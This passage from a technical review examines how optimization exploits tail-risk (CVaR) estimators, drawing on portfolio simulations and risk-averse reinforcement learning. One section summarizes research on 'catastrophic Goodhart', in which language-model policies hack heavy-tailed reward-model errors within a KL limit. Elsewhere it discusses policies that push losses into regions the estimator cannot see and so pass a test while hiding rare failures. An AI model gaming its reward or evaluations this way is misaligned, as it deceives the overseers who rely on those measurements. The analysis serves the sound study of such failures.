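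In a typical sample, about 0.7% of possible outcomes are worse than any observed. Selling protection against them lowers the loss in all other outcomes to 23.7, which is also the perceived CVaR. The actual CVaR is 34.2, worse than the 30 the investor would have had by promising a fixed amount. This optimizer puts its large loss just past the worst observed outcome, much as the VaR optimizer put its loss just past the quantile. Both move harm to where the estimator doesn't count it, which is exploitation in the strong sense.

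More data shrinks the unobserved region. With 1,000 past outcomes, the same strategy typically gives a perceived CVaR of 28.1 and an actual one of 29.1, which is very close to the true optimum. The difference is small because the cap of 100 limits the losses the investor can place in the 0.07% of outcomes that remain unobserved. A higher cap would require more data to get as close.

### Blind spots that the estimator creates

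Some estimators leave out part of the tail even when it is in the data. The two examples below are inferences from the estimators' formulas, except where a source is named.

The truncated estimator of Prashanth and colleagues discards losses above a cut, which was about 69 for the hundredth run in the earlier example. A policy with an occasional loss of 60 can therefore lower its estimated risk by increasing that loss to 80. Capping losses at the cut instead of discarding them removes this incentive, but a loss of 80 then raises the estimate as much as a loss of 80 million. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) points out the same problem with clipped rewards, since a stock-trading agent whose rewards stay within fixed bounds has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

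The guarantee for this estimator assumes that the average of |X|^p is at most u, and the example used p = 1.25 and u = 6. For a policy that loses 1,000,000 once in 100,000 runs, that average is about 316. An analyst may therefore choose u correctly for the original policy, and the optimizer may then find another policy that exceeds it.

The other blind spot comes from a simple way of fitting the generalized Pareto distribution. Instead of maximizing the probability of the data, the method of moments matches the mean and variance of the excesses over the threshold. For this distribution, the squared mean divided by the variance equals 1 − 2ξ, so the estimated shape is

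ξ = 1/2 − mean² / (2 × variance)

The last term is always positive, so the estimate is always below 1/2, however heavy the true tail is. The formula assumes the variance is finite, which is true only for shapes below 1/2. With a heavier tail, the sample variance keeps growing as data accumulate, and the estimate approaches 1/2.

This puts a ceiling on the estimated CVaR. Let M be the mean excess over the threshold u, and let s be the probability of exceeding u, divided by α. Substituting ξ = 1/2 into the earlier CVaR formula gives a ceiling of u + M(2√s − 1). At s = 50, the estimate is at most 13.1 times M above the threshold.

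An optimizer can exploit the ceiling by lowering the mean excess while making the tail heavier. Take two policies that exceed a threshold of 10 equally often, with s = 50:

| Policy | Mean excess | True shape | True CVaR | Estimate with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 59 | 59 |
| B | 3.5 | 0.8 | 109 | 56 |

The method ranks B as safer, although its true CVaR is nearly twice as high. More runs do not help, because the error comes from the formula, not the sample. A held-out test with the same estimator would produce the same wrong ranking.

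### Heavy-tailed errors in a learned reward

*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves a related result about training language models. Developers often train a model to maximize a learned reward, which predicts how much people would like a response. The prediction has errors, so developers also penalize the model for moving away from the original model, as measured by the KL divergence between the two models' outputs. Kwa and colleagues ask whether this penalty ensures a good result when the reward is the true value of a response plus an error.

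Whether a KL limit bounds the reward a policy can reach depends on the tail of the error. A tail is heavy here if it falls more slowly than every exponential, as all power-law tails do. If the original model's rewards have a heavy tail, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. It does so by very rarely producing responses with enormous rewards.

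For example, suppose a new policy gives probability 1/100,000 to responses with rewards above 1,000,000, which adds at least 10 to the average reward. Its KL divergence from the original model is roughly this probability times the logarithm of the factor by which the policy increased it. If the original model's rewards are Pareto with tail index 1.5, such responses had a probability of one in a billion, and the KL divergence is about 0.0001. If the rewards are exponential with mean 1, the original probability was e^(−1,000,000), and the KL divergence is about 10. Blanchet and Murthy rejected KL divergence for worst-case extrapolation because of the same weakness.

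If the enormous rewards come from errors and true value has a light tail, the new policy's responses are on average hardly better than the original model's. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. But if error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises the average true value without limit. They find a similar contrast when the optimizer picks at random among responses whose reward exceeds a rising threshold.

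The theorem proves that bad policies exist but does not show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, training is more likely to raise both the reward and the divergence, which could still improve true value. They also tested the tails of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal. Random token strings gave a similar result for the Pythia model and an ambiguous one for Starling.

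A search for high-reward strings also failed to find one that would raise the average reward much for little KL divergence. Using the best string 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13. This is evidence of light tails in two small models, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings. Light tails may not be enough to protect true quality. Earlier experiments on reward-model overoptimization found that true quality fell under strong optimization, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in those reward models were not independent of quality.

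All of this concerns errors in a reward, and the theorem does not carry over directly to errors in an estimate of tail risk. If losses cannot be negative, a reward equal to minus the estimated loss cannot exceed zero, so no policy can gain an enormous reward from a rare error.

But the arithmetic of the KL penalty does carry over. Suppose the original controller takes a dangerous shortcut once in a trillion runs, and optimization raises this to once in 100,000. The resulting KL divergence is about 0.00015. At a loss of 1,000,000 per failure, the change adds 200 to the CVaR at α = 0.05. A tight KL limit therefore does little to prevent a rare catastrophe, even if it keeps the controller's ordinary behavior almost unchanged.

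## Simulations with a known truth: optimized portfolios

In a portfolio simulation, the experimenter draws a short history from a known distribution of returns and gives it to an optimizer. The experimenter then compares the perceived CVaR of the portfolio the optimizer picks with that portfolio's actual CVaR.

### Five assets and fifty histories

Lim and colleagues ran this experiment with five assets whose average returns and covariances came from 299 months of US stock index data. They drew 50 histories of 50 months, 50 of 200 months and 50 of 400 months. For each history, a solver found the portfolio with the lowest empirical CVaR at α = 0.01. Portfolios could include short positions, which are bets that an asset's price will fall.

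They repeated this in three markets. In the first, returns are normally distributed. In the second, a shock hits all five assets at once in 5% of months, with an exponentially distributed loss that averages 10% of the portfolio's value. The third also has shocks in 5% of months, but their size has a power tail with index 2.5.

The worst 1% of 50 months is half a month, so the empirical CVaR of a 50-month history is its largest monthly loss. With 200 months, it is the average of the two largest losses, and with 400 months, the average of the four largest.

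The table gives the lowest and highest values across the 50 histories, in basis points (hundredths of a percent) per month. The last column describes portfolios that a solver chose by minimizing variance on the same kind of data.

| Market | Months | Perceived CVaR | Actual CVaR | Actual CVaR, minimum variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 | 165–380 | 465–723 | 465–560 |
| Normal | 200 | 314–494 | 466–657 | 463–481 |
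| Normal | 400 | 377–497 | 464–562 | 463–472 |
| Exponential shocks | 50 | 188–4,706 | 2,204–11,120 | 2,298–2,391 |
| Exponential shocks | 200 | 1,020–4,738 | 2,202–4,258 | 2,332–2,374 |
| Exponential shocks | 400 | 1,240–3,439 | 2,194–2,876 | 2,339–2,376 |
| Power-tail shocks | 50 | 255–687 | 1,043–2,758 | 990–2,151 |
| Power-tail shocks | 200 | 480–837 | 1,007–1,403 | 974–1,764 |
| Power-tail shocks | 400 | 555–946 | 988–1,177 | 980–1,580 |

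In the normal market with 50 months, the highest perceived CVaR (380) is below the lowest actual CVaR (465), so the estimate was too low for all 50 portfolios. The same is true of the power-tail market at all three lengths. In the exponential market, the ranges overlap. With 200 months in that market, the highest perceived CVaR exceeds the highest actual CVaR, so at least one portfolio was less risky than estimated, presumably because its history contained an unusually large shock.

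Part of this gap would exist without any optimization. In the normal market, the estimates are slightly too low even for randomly drawn portfolios. Lim and colleagues show this only in a scatter plot and give no average, but the normal distribution gives the approximate size of the error. The largest of 50 normal losses is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean loss, while the true CVaR at α = 0.01 is 2.67 standard deviations above it. The estimate for a fixed portfolio is therefore about 16% too low.

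The ranges imply a gap of at least 18% between perceived and actual CVaR for every optimized portfolio, and most gaps must have been larger. The portfolio with the lowest perceived CVaR, 165, had an actual CVaR at least 2.8 times as high.

### Adding a target return

Investors usually want the lowest risk for a given expected return, so they must also estimate expected returns. In the normal market with 50 months and a target of 40 basis points a month, the actual CVaR of the resulting portfolios ranged from 490 to 2,150. When Lim and colleagues gave the solver the true average returns, the range narrowed to 621–942. The perceived CVaR was still only 171–588.

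With the same target and the true average returns, 50 months of data from the exponential market gave actual values of 2,736–10,610 and perceived values of 1,053–4,957. (The paper's discussion gives these figures for portfolios without a target, but its table lists them under this problem.) In the power-tail market, the actual values were 1,123–1,778 and the perceived values 469–916.

The power-tail market has the heavier tail but the lower CVaR, because its shocks are easier to hedge. A shock in that market moves each asset by a fixed multiple of the same random number, so shorting the most exposed asset can cancel much of the shock. In the exponential market, the random part of the shock is the same for every asset, so no mix of assets can avoid it.

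### Variance as a substitute for CVaR

Minimizing variance often gave a lower actual CVaR than minimizing CVaR itself. In the normal market, the two problems have the same solution if the return target is fixed and the distribution is known, so they differ only in how precisely a solver can find that solution from data. Variance uses every month, while the empirical CVaR uses only the worst few.

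Without a target return, the power-tail market was an exception. As the histories grew from 50 to 400 months, the spread of actual CVaR fell from 1,715 to 189 for the minimum-CVaR portfolios, but only from 1,161 to 600 for the minimum-variance ones. A likely reason is that the sample variance averages squared losses, and squaring halves the tail index from 2.5 to 1.25. With n months of data, the error in such an average shrinks only like n^(−0.2), while the error in the empirical CVaR shrinks like n^(−0.5).

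This advantage disappeared when the solver had to meet a target of 40 basis points and was given the true average returns. The spread after 400 months was then 187 for CVaR and 69 for variance. Variance also did better in all three markets at 50 months, which Lim and colleagues consider the most realistic case because analysts rarely use financial data more than five years old.

### When the estimated risk has no minimum

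With more assets, empirical CVaR may have no minimum. Suppose asset A returns 3% in one month and 1% in the next, while asset B returns 2% and then −1%. An investor who puts everything into A gains at least 1% each month. If they also short B for twice their wealth and put the proceeds into A, they gain 5% each month. If they short B for 100 times their wealth, they gain at least 103% each month. Empirical CVaR falls without limit as the short position grows.

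*Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Coherent Risk Measures* (Kondor and Varga-Haszonits, 2008) proves that this affects every coherent risk measure. Coherent measures, including CVaR, satisfy four conditions: a portfolio that never loses has no positive risk, combining portfolios never increases total risk, doubling a portfolio doubles its risk, and adding a guaranteed gain to a portfolio lowers its risk by that amount.

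Suppose, for contradiction, that some portfolio has the lowest estimated risk, R. Let d be a combination of long and short positions that costs nothing and gains at least c in every sampled period, where c is positive. The estimated risk of d is then at most −c. Adding k copies of d to the portfolio gives an estimated risk of at most R − kc. This is lower than R, so no portfolio has the lowest estimated risk.

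If A and B have the same return distribution, A's lead in the sample was luck. Shorting B to buy A then has no expected gain, and as the position grows, the actual CVaR rises without limit while the perceived CVaR falls without limit.

A ρ-arbitrage allows the same unlimited scaling even when the true distribution is known. Herdegen and Khan (2020) prove in *Mean-ρ portfolio selection and ρ-arbitrage for coherent risk measures* that a positively homogeneous risk measure can rule out ρ-arbitrage only if it is as conservative as the worst possible loss. With a finite sample, even that is not enough, because the worst loss in the sample can be far smaller than the worst possible loss.

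A ban on short selling, or any other limit on positions, keeps the solution finite. Kondor and Varga-Haszonits point out that the solver will still push whichever asset looks best by chance in the sample to its limit, and that this may be a different asset in a new sample.

### How many observations the optimizer needs

Kondor and Varga-Haszonits give the exact probability that the largest observed loss, which is the empirical CVaR at very small α, has a minimum. The formula covers elliptical distributions, which include the normal and Student's t. With N assets and T periods, the probability equals the chance of getting at least N − 1 heads in T − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For two assets and two periods, it is one half.

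With 100 assets, a minimum exists in about 9% of samples of 180 periods, 56% of samples of 200 periods and 93% of samples of 220 periods. As the number of assets N and the number of periods T grow, the change becomes a sharp threshold at N/T = 1/2. The threshold is also very close to 1/2 for CVaR at α = 0.01 or 0.05. Ten years of monthly data provide 120 observations, so a solver could not reliably find a minimum for more than about 60 assets.

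Lim and colleagues' experiments were far from this threshold. With five assets and 50 months, the chance that no minimum exists is less than one in a billion, so their results show that a large risk gap can arise even when a minimum exists.

A larger α uses more of the data but lowers the threshold. At α = 1 the threshold is zero, because CVaR is then the average loss, and a solver can always reduce that by shorting other assets to buy more of the one with the highest average return in the sample.

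Minimizing variance is less sensitive to estimation error than minimizing CVaR. A minimum exists whenever there are more observations than assets. Varga-Haszonits and Kondor (2008), in *The instability of downside risk measures*, report that with normal returns, the chosen portfolio's actual risk is typically about 1/√(1 − N/T) times the lowest achievable risk. The excess is 12% at N/T = 0.2 and 41% at N/T = 0.5, where the error under CVaR is already infinite.

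They also tested whether fitting a normal distribution to the returns would remove the instability. If a portfolio's returns are normal, its CVaR is φσ − μ, where μ is its expected return, σ is its standard deviation, and φ is a constant that equals 2.06 at α = 0.05. The estimated CVaR has a minimum only if every zero-cost combination of long and short positions has a sample mean below φ times its sample standard deviation.

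With many assets, some combination may pass that mark by luck. If no asset has a true expected gain, the highest such ratio in a large sample is about √(N/(T − N)), which reaches 2.06 when N/T is about 0.81. Fitting the correct type of distribution therefore allows more assets for the same amount of data, but optimization still fails beyond some point.

### Contour maps of the error

Even when a minimum exists, the chosen portfolio can still be poor. In *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*, Caccioli, Kondor and Papp (2015) calculated how the estimation error depends on N/T and α in the region where a minimum exists. Each line on their contour maps joins combinations of N/T and α with the same relative error. The error grows without limit near the boundary of the region.

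Their calculation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics for averaging over random samples. One of its steps has no rigorous proof in this setting, so they checked the results by simulation and found complete agreement. They assumed independent, normally distributed returns, which makes the true CVaR easy to calculate.

They conclude that the error is very large unless there are many more observations than assets. An acceptable error required an unrealistic amount of data for any reasonable number of assets. Raising α would not solve this, because a 5% error requires about the same ratio of assets to observations at different values of α. Fitting a normal distribution reduced the error, but not enough for realistic portfolios.

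Caccioli and colleagues expect real markets to be worse, because their returns have heavier tails and their behavior changes over time. Simulations with returns from a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a power-law tail, supported the expectation about heavier tails.

### Limiting the uncertainty of the estimate

One reply is to avoid portfolios whose risk is hard to estimate. El Karoui, Lim and Vahn (2018), in *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization*, minimize the empirical CVaR subject to two limits, one on the estimated variance of the portfolio's average return and the other on the estimated variance of its empirical CVaR. The second is approximately

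Var[(X − t)⁺] / (nα²)

where t is the quantile. It is large when the CVaR estimate depends on a few widely scattered tail losses. They prove that a solver can handle these limits efficiently, although the problem initially appears to require a search over many combinations.

They also propose a simpler method for elliptical returns, which is to minimize the sample variance. As with normal returns, the portfolio with the lowest variance at a given expected return also has the lowest CVaR.

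The simulations used ten assets with average returns and covariances taken from 500 days of US stock returns. The solver received 250 days of data, so at α = 0.05 the empirical CVaR depended on the worst 12.5 days. With normally distributed returns and no correction, the actual CVaR of portfolios with an expected return of 0.1% a day ranged from 1.3% to 4%.

In a market with normally distributed returns and in one with heavier-tailed elliptical returns, both methods brought portfolios closer to the best achievable combinations of risk and return. Minimizing variance did best in both markets, followed by the version with limits. In a third market, where a shock with an exponential tail hit all assets on 5% of days, the version with limits did best, and minimizing variance was no better than the uncorrected method.

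These results show lower actual risk on average. But they compare the chosen portfolios with the true optimum, so they don't show how closely the perceived risk matched the actual risk.

The third market is also a weak test of protection against rare losses, because a sample of 250 days contains about 12 shocks and the chance that it contains none is about 3 in a million. If a portfolio's severe losses were absent from the data, the limits would not exclude it, and neither would a z-score.

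### Optimizing with a less extreme tail

Deo and Murthy tested their extrapolation method on portfolios of assets with heavy-tailed losses. The method minimizes CVaR at a small tail fraction, α, using the gradient of CVaR, which shows how the risk changes as the portfolio's weights change. It estimates the gradient at a larger tail fraction, α₀, and multiplies it by (α₀/α)^ξ.

This factor changes the length of the gradient but not its direction, so the solver moves towards the portfolio with the lowest empirical CVaR at α₀. The estimate of ξ affects the reported risk but not which portfolio is optimal. The choice of portfolio improves because it is based on more observations. With 400 days of data, α = 0.005 leaves two days in the tail, while α₀ = 0.1 leaves 40.

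Deo and Murthy simulated twelve assets with dependence and tails modeled on S&P 500 stocks, and did not allow short selling. They used 100,000 fresh samples to measure the true CVaR of each chosen portfolio. At α = 0.005 with 400 days of data, the extrapolation method's portfolio had a CVaR about 17% away from the best achievable value. The ordinary method needed more than 1,600 days to get as close.

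They also applied both estimators to actual stock returns, using 100 overlapping windows of 300 days. At α = 0.01, the variance of the extrapolated CVaR across windows was 162, compared with 303 for the ordinary estimate, and the two had similar means. The extrapolated estimate was more stable, but nobody knows the true CVaR of those stocks, so the comparison doesn't show which estimate was more accurate.

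The method relies on portfolios ranking in roughly the same order at α₀ as at α. Deo and Murthy prove that this holds in the limit for a broad class of heavy-tailed losses. But if an asset has a separate way to crash that rarely appears among its worst 10% of days, the gradient at α₀ barely reflects that risk, so the solver does little to limit it.

### Where the added losses fall

Lim and colleagues' random portfolios isolate the error for a fixed policy. The additional gap for optimized portfolios combines selection bias with any real increase in risk, and their design does not separate the two. But risk did increase for some portfolios. With 50 months of normally distributed returns, minimizing CVaR produced portfolios with an actual CVaR as high as 723, while the lowest achievable was about 463.

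In a market where returns are jointly normal, this increase cannot come from rare, large losses that ordinary months give no sign of. Every portfolio's loss is also normal, so its tail depends only on its mean and standard deviation. A portfolio with a high CVaR also fluctuates more in ordinary months, and new data would tend to show this. The same applies to the normal markets that Caccioli and colleagues studied.

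The change is more serious in the exponential market. Under that market's formula, a portfolio without short positions has an actual CVaR of at most about 2,900 basis points, but some of the chosen portfolios had actual CVaRs near 11,000, so they must have contained very large long and short positions.

A likely explanation is that the solver was reacting to one huge shock in the sample. Each shock combines a random part with a constant loss, which differs by about 100 basis points between the most and least affected assets. Shorting the most affected asset heavily to buy the others therefore reduces the worst loss in the sample. It also causes large fluctuations in ordinary months, but with only 50 months to fit, the solver can find positions whose fluctuations happened to be mild in those months.

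If this explanation is right, optimization reduced losses in the sample by creating larger ones outside it, and the actual outcome was much worse. However, the new losses would occur mostly in ordinary months, so another 50 months of data would probably reveal them, unlike the flaw in the shortcut controller, which would almost certainly pass a second test.

None of these simulations shows that optimization moved losses into a tail too rare to appear in the data. The assets are stocks or stock indices, and the simulated solvers could not trade options or other contracts that pay a steady income in exchange for a rare, very large loss. Deo and Murthy's simulation comes closest to allowing this, because its assets have tails of different weights. A solver with only two tail days in its data could move money into an asset whose heavy tail had not yet appeared. Deo and Murthy report the total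 error of the chosen portfolios, which does not show how often that happened.

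## Simulations with a known truth: reinforcement-learning policies

In the portfolio simulations, asset returns did not depend on which portfolio the solver chose. In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by acting repeatedly in an environment, usually a simulated one, and its actions influence what happens next. So each update to the policy changes the distribution of losses, and an estimate made before the update describes the old policy.

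The usual response is to draw a new batch of runs for each update. This limits selection bias, because a lucky batch affects only one update, while a portfolio solver can fit every chance pattern in a single history. But it doesn't deal with rare failures. Suppose training has begun to favor the shortcut from the earlier example, which avoids common losses but fails once in 100,000 runs. With 1,000 runs per batch, about 99 batches in 100 contain no failure, and those updates make the shortcut more likely. The remaining batch pushes the policy very hard in the other direction. Without a limit on their size, the updates may be roughly right on average, but many training programs cap each update to keep learning stable, and a capped update from the batch with a failure cannot offset the other 99.

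### The sampled CVaR gradient

To reduce CVaR, a training algorithm needs its gradient, which shows how CVaR responds to small changes in the policy's parameters. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived a formula that an algorithm can estimate from runs alone. For losses, it is

∇CVaR = E[ (X − q) · ∇log p(run), given X ≥ q ]

where q is the quantile and p(run) is the probability of the whole run under the policy. The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula offers a quick way to see why. Changing the policy also moves the quantile, but the expression in that formula is flat at its minimum, so a small movement of the threshold has no effect. Only the change in the average excess over a fixed threshold remains.

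The algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the current policy N times and record the losses.
2. Sort the losses and take the empirical quantile, q̂.
3. For each run with a loss above q̂, add up the gradients of the log-probabilities of the actions the policy took, and multiply the sum by X − q̂.
4. Add up these products and divide by αN.
5. Move the parameters a small step in the opposite direction.

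The environment's probabilities do not depend on the parameters, so they drop out of step 3 and the algorithm does not need to know them. The algorithm discourages the actions in a run whose loss is 10 above the quantile ten times as strongly as those in a run whose loss is 1 above it. Runs with losses below the quantile have no direct influence.

The estimate is biased because it uses the empirical quantile in place of the true one. Tamar and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/2). Their proof that training converges to a local optimum requires batches that grow without limit, although slowly. With suitable step sizes, (log i)⁴ runs at update i are enough, or about 2,300 runs at the thousandth update. The proof also assumes that losses are bounded.

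Subtracting the quantile in step 3 is essential because the gradient can otherwise have the wrong sign. If the loss is normal with mean θ and standard deviation 1, raising θ by one unit raises CVaR by one unit, so the correct gradient is 1. At α = 0.5, leaving out the subtraction gives a gradient of 1 + 0.8θ, which is negative when θ is below −1.25.

Tamar and colleagues tested the method on Tetris, with 1,000 games per update and α = 0.05. They gave larger rewards for clearing several lines at once, which encourages a player to take risks. Compared with ordinary training, CVaR training gave a lower average score but better results in the worst games, and the policy avoided building the deep wells that make large clearances possible. They measured CVaR at each update on independent games, so the actual risk did improve. But they did not report the training batch's estimate, so the risk gap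 is unknown. The test games also had the same rules as the training games.

### Training that ignores successful strategies

In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues identified a different weakness of this gradient. When training uses only the worst runs, it may never learn from a strategy that succeeds.

The demonstration uses a maze. The agent loses a point per step, up to 32, and gains 16 for reaching a target. The short route crosses a zone where, in 20% of runs, a guard imposes a penalty drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 32 points. The penalty averages 6.4 points over all runs, and the short route is best on average. In the worst 5% of runs, however, the penalty averages about 76 points, so a longer route around the guard has the lower CVaR.

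Training used 400 runs per update and α = 0.05, so only the worst 20 runs counted. The agent took the long route in up to half the runs in a batch, but none of those runs ranked among the worst 20. In most batches, the worst 20 runs reached neither the guard nor the target, and all lost exactly 32 points. Each of these losses equaled the empirical quantile, so every excess over the quantile was zero, and so was the gradient.

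Greenberg and colleagues prove that such a policy is very unlikely to recover. If the losses in its worst β share are all identical, and β is greater than α, the chance of escaping within n updates is at most

n · exp(−2N(β − α)²)

With β = 0.25, α = 0.05 and N = 400, the bound is about 1 in 80 million even after a million updates, and a larger batch makes it smaller. The initial controller in the shortcut example, which has a loss of 20 in one run out of ten, would be stuck for the same reason at α = 0.05, so training would find neither the shortcut nor a real improvement.

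This failure can occur without a risk gap. An agent that wanders until its time runs out has a poor policy and loses 32 points, but the estimate matches that loss exactly.

The remedy has two parts. Training starts at α = 1, where every run counts, and lowers α to its target over the first 80% of updates. Meanwhile, an importance sampler learns which conditions lead to bad outcomes and produces them more often, for example by making the guard appear more often and charge a higher fee on average. In the maze, the agent did not learn the long route with the sampler alone, and it took the short route with the gradual schedule alone. It learned the long route when both were used.

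In a second test, at α = 0.01, a car had to follow an erratic driver without colliding. The combined method reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% relative to the comparison methods and avoided the rare accidents that occurred under a policy trained to minimize average cost. The standard CVaR method did worse than that policy even when measured by CVaR.

These are test scores of the final policies, so they measure actual risk but not the error in the training estimates. The dangerous condition was also far from rare. The lead driver braked hard in 0.2% of its actions, so with 20 actions per run, about 4% of runs included emergency braking.

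Later methods let more runs influence the gradient by fitting a curve to all losses above a moderate threshold, but the gradient may still ignore successful runs. At one stage of the maze experiment, as many as 90% of runs reached neither the guard nor the target, so a threshold among the worst 20% of losses could exclude every successful run.

### Training on a fitted tail

In *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024) replaced the empirical CVaR with a peaks-over-threshold estimate. At each update, their algorithm fits a generalized Pareto tail to the current policy's losses. It then changes one parameter slightly, runs the policy again with the same random numbers, and fits a new tail above the same threshold. The difference between the two CVaR estimates gives the slope for that parameter. Each parameter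 needs its own batch of runs, so the method suits only policies with very few parameters.

The first task had a known answer. The loss followed a generalized Pareto distribution, and the policy's single parameter controlled the distribution's scale, which was smallest when the parameter was 0.4. With 2,000 runs per update and α = 0.002, the empirical estimate relied on about four runs. Over 50 repetitions, the policy parameter got close to 0.4 in fewer updates with the fitted tail than with the empirical estimate, and the difference was greater when the tail was heavier. The true minimum CVaR was about 95 when the distribution's shape parameter was 0.4 and about 1,800 when it was 0.8.

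The second task was to hedge an option that a bank had sold. The bank could buy other options to offset the risk of large price moves, but they were expensive, so the policy had to choose what proportion of that risk to remove. Davar and colleagues simulated a million price paths for each of several proportions to find the best one. At α = 0.001, it was about 60%, with a CVaR of 40.4.

Davar and colleagues then trained policies with either 1,000 or 10,000 paths per update. Estimates from the fitted tail had much smaller errors than the empirical CVaR, especially with 1,000 paths, where the worst 0.1% is a single path. Neither method converged to the true optimum, which they attribute to the bias of both estimators in finite samples.

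This experiment comes closest, of those described here, to measuring the risk gap, because it compares the training estimate with a true value or one based on a far larger sample. But it reports the error as a root mean square, which does not show whether the estimates were too low or too high. It also compares the estimates with the CVaR of the best policy, not of the policy the algorithm had reached at that update. The results therefore do not show whether optimization had increased the understatement, although some error remained after training had settled.

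The first task could not have shown exploitation, because changing the scale multiplies every loss by the same factor. A policy that reduces moderate losses must therefore also reduce extreme ones. The hedging policy had more influence on the shape of its losses, but it still had only one number to adjust.

### Differentiating through the fit

Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, extend the method to neural networks, which have far too many parameters to change one at a time. They estimate the tail by the method of moments, which uses a mean and variance that change smoothly with the losses. The losses change smoothly with the network's parameters, so software can calculate the gradient for all parameters together if the threshold is held fixed. Pérez Mendoza and Godin prove that this is the exact gradient of the sample estimate, and note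 that the proof does not extend to the gradient of the true CVaR.

The fitted and empirical gradients weight the losses differently. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs exceed the threshold and α = 0.001. The empirical CVaR is then the largest loss, so its gradient depends only on that run. If the fitted shape is near 1/2, the upper limit for this method, adding 1 to any of the 50 losses raises the fitted estimate by roughly 0.25. An optimizer can then add 40 to the largest loss and still lower the fitted estimate by taking 1 off each of the other 49. This follows from the formula, and the experiments did not test for it.

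A sequence of goodness-of-fit tests selects the threshold. If no threshold is acceptable, training uses the empirical CVaR for that update. Pérez Mendoza and Godin do not report how often this happened. The procedure also rejects any fitted shape above 0.99, but a method-of-moments estimate can't get that high, so this check never rejects anything.

Their control task resembles the earlier one, with two parameters and an optimum at (2, −1). The losses had a shape of 0.4, and each update used 2,000 runs at α = 0.01, which leaves 20 in the tail. Starting from (4, −3), the fitted method reached about (1.99, −0.99) after 100 updates. The empirical CVaR followed a similar path, so the new gradient works on this task but shows little advantage over the old one.

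In the main experiment, a network hedged a sold option by setting how much stock to hold on each of 63 trading days. The stock started at 100 and the option paid out only above 140, a price the stock was unlikely to reach without one of the market's rare upward jumps. Training minimized CVaR at α = 0.001.

Over four training runs, the fitted method reduced validation CVaR faster than the other method for about the first 15 of 50 epochs, and varied less between runs. After about 20 epochs, the two methods had similar validation CVaR.

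Pérez Mendoza and Godin then tested trained policies on 100,000 new paths. They also generated 3,000 paths on which the option's payout was among the highest 0.1%. Getting that many would ordinarily require generating about three million paths.

| Hedging loss | Empirical CVaR, all paths | Fitted tail, all paths | Empirical CVaR, extreme paths | Fitted tail, extreme paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
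| Median | −0.63 | −0.40 | 16.52 | 9.13 |
| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Largest | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The policies performed almost equally well on ordinary paths, but on extreme paths the fitted method's mean loss was 43% lower. Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that this does not imply an equal reduction in overall risk. The extreme paths are those with the highest payout before hedging, and a hedged position may lose most on other paths.

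CVaR is the highest average loss over any set of outcomes with total probability α, so the empirical method's policy must have had a CVaR of at least about 17.5. If the fitted policy's CVaR was similar, as in the validation runs, its worst 0.1% of paths also averaged at least that much, although its losses on the extreme paths averaged only 10. Some of its worst losses must then have come on other paths. Harm would have shifted between market conditions, but the estimator would still measure it, since CVaR counts losses under all of them.

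They repeated the experiment with 50,000, 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 training paths, which put between 50 and 400 paths in the worst 0.1%. The fitted method had lower losses on the extreme paths at every size, and neither method clearly improved with more data. The fitted method's advantage is hard to explain by scarce tail data alone, because an advantage from using scarce data better should shrink as the data accumulate. The methods also weight moderate and extreme losses differently, which may be part of the explanation. The effect of α is also unclear, because they used 0.01 only in the control task and 0.001 only in the hedging task.

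The hedging experiment reports losses on fresh paths, but it does not compare the estimated CVaR at the end of training with the true CVaR of the same policy, so it cannot show whether the risk gap grew. The missing comparison matters because the hedger's trades do not affect the stock price. The same price paths can therefore be reused for every update, and a network could fit their chance features much as a portfolio solver does. For the largest training set, the ordinary test sample was also only a quarter as large as the training sample.

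The test also contained no failure mode that was missing from training. Jumps occur on about 2.5% of paths, so even the smallest training set had more than 1,200 paths with jumps, and the extreme test paths came from the same market model as the training paths.

One well-known way to hide losses is a doubling strategy, in which a hedger increases its position after each loss to win the money back. This usually succeeds but occasionally ends in ruin. Pérez Mendoza and Godin also imposed a leverage limit to prevent such strategies, because they are unrealistic and distort the assessment of tail risk. The limit is sensible in a test of hedging, but the experiment therefore does not show whether either estimator would have rewarded doubling strategies.

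### Tails fitted to a network's own predictions

Many reinforcement-learning systems include a critic, a second network that predicts future outcomes for each situation and action. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a critic that predicts a whole distribution of outcomes, and fits a generalized Pareto tail to the worst 4%. The paper shows that this makes estimates of extreme quantiles less variable if the true tail has the assumed form. But the algorithm fits the tail to the critic's predictions, not directly to observed losses, so it also extrapolates any error in those predictions.

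In one experiment, simulated robots learned to walk and received a penalty with 5% probability whenever they exceeded a limit on their speed or angle. Robots trained with a new risk-averse method exceeded the limit on about 3% to 4% of steps, compared with 11% to 56% for three other risk-averse methods. In a navigation task with a penalty probability of 3%, the figures were 2.6% for the new method and 13% to 22% for the others.

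These penalties were unlikely on any one step, but many could occur during training. A walking robot that spent a fifth of its 100,000 training steps beyond the limit would incur about 1,000 of them. The tests therefore show that the method can learn from infrequent penalties, but not that it can anticipate one it has never encountered.

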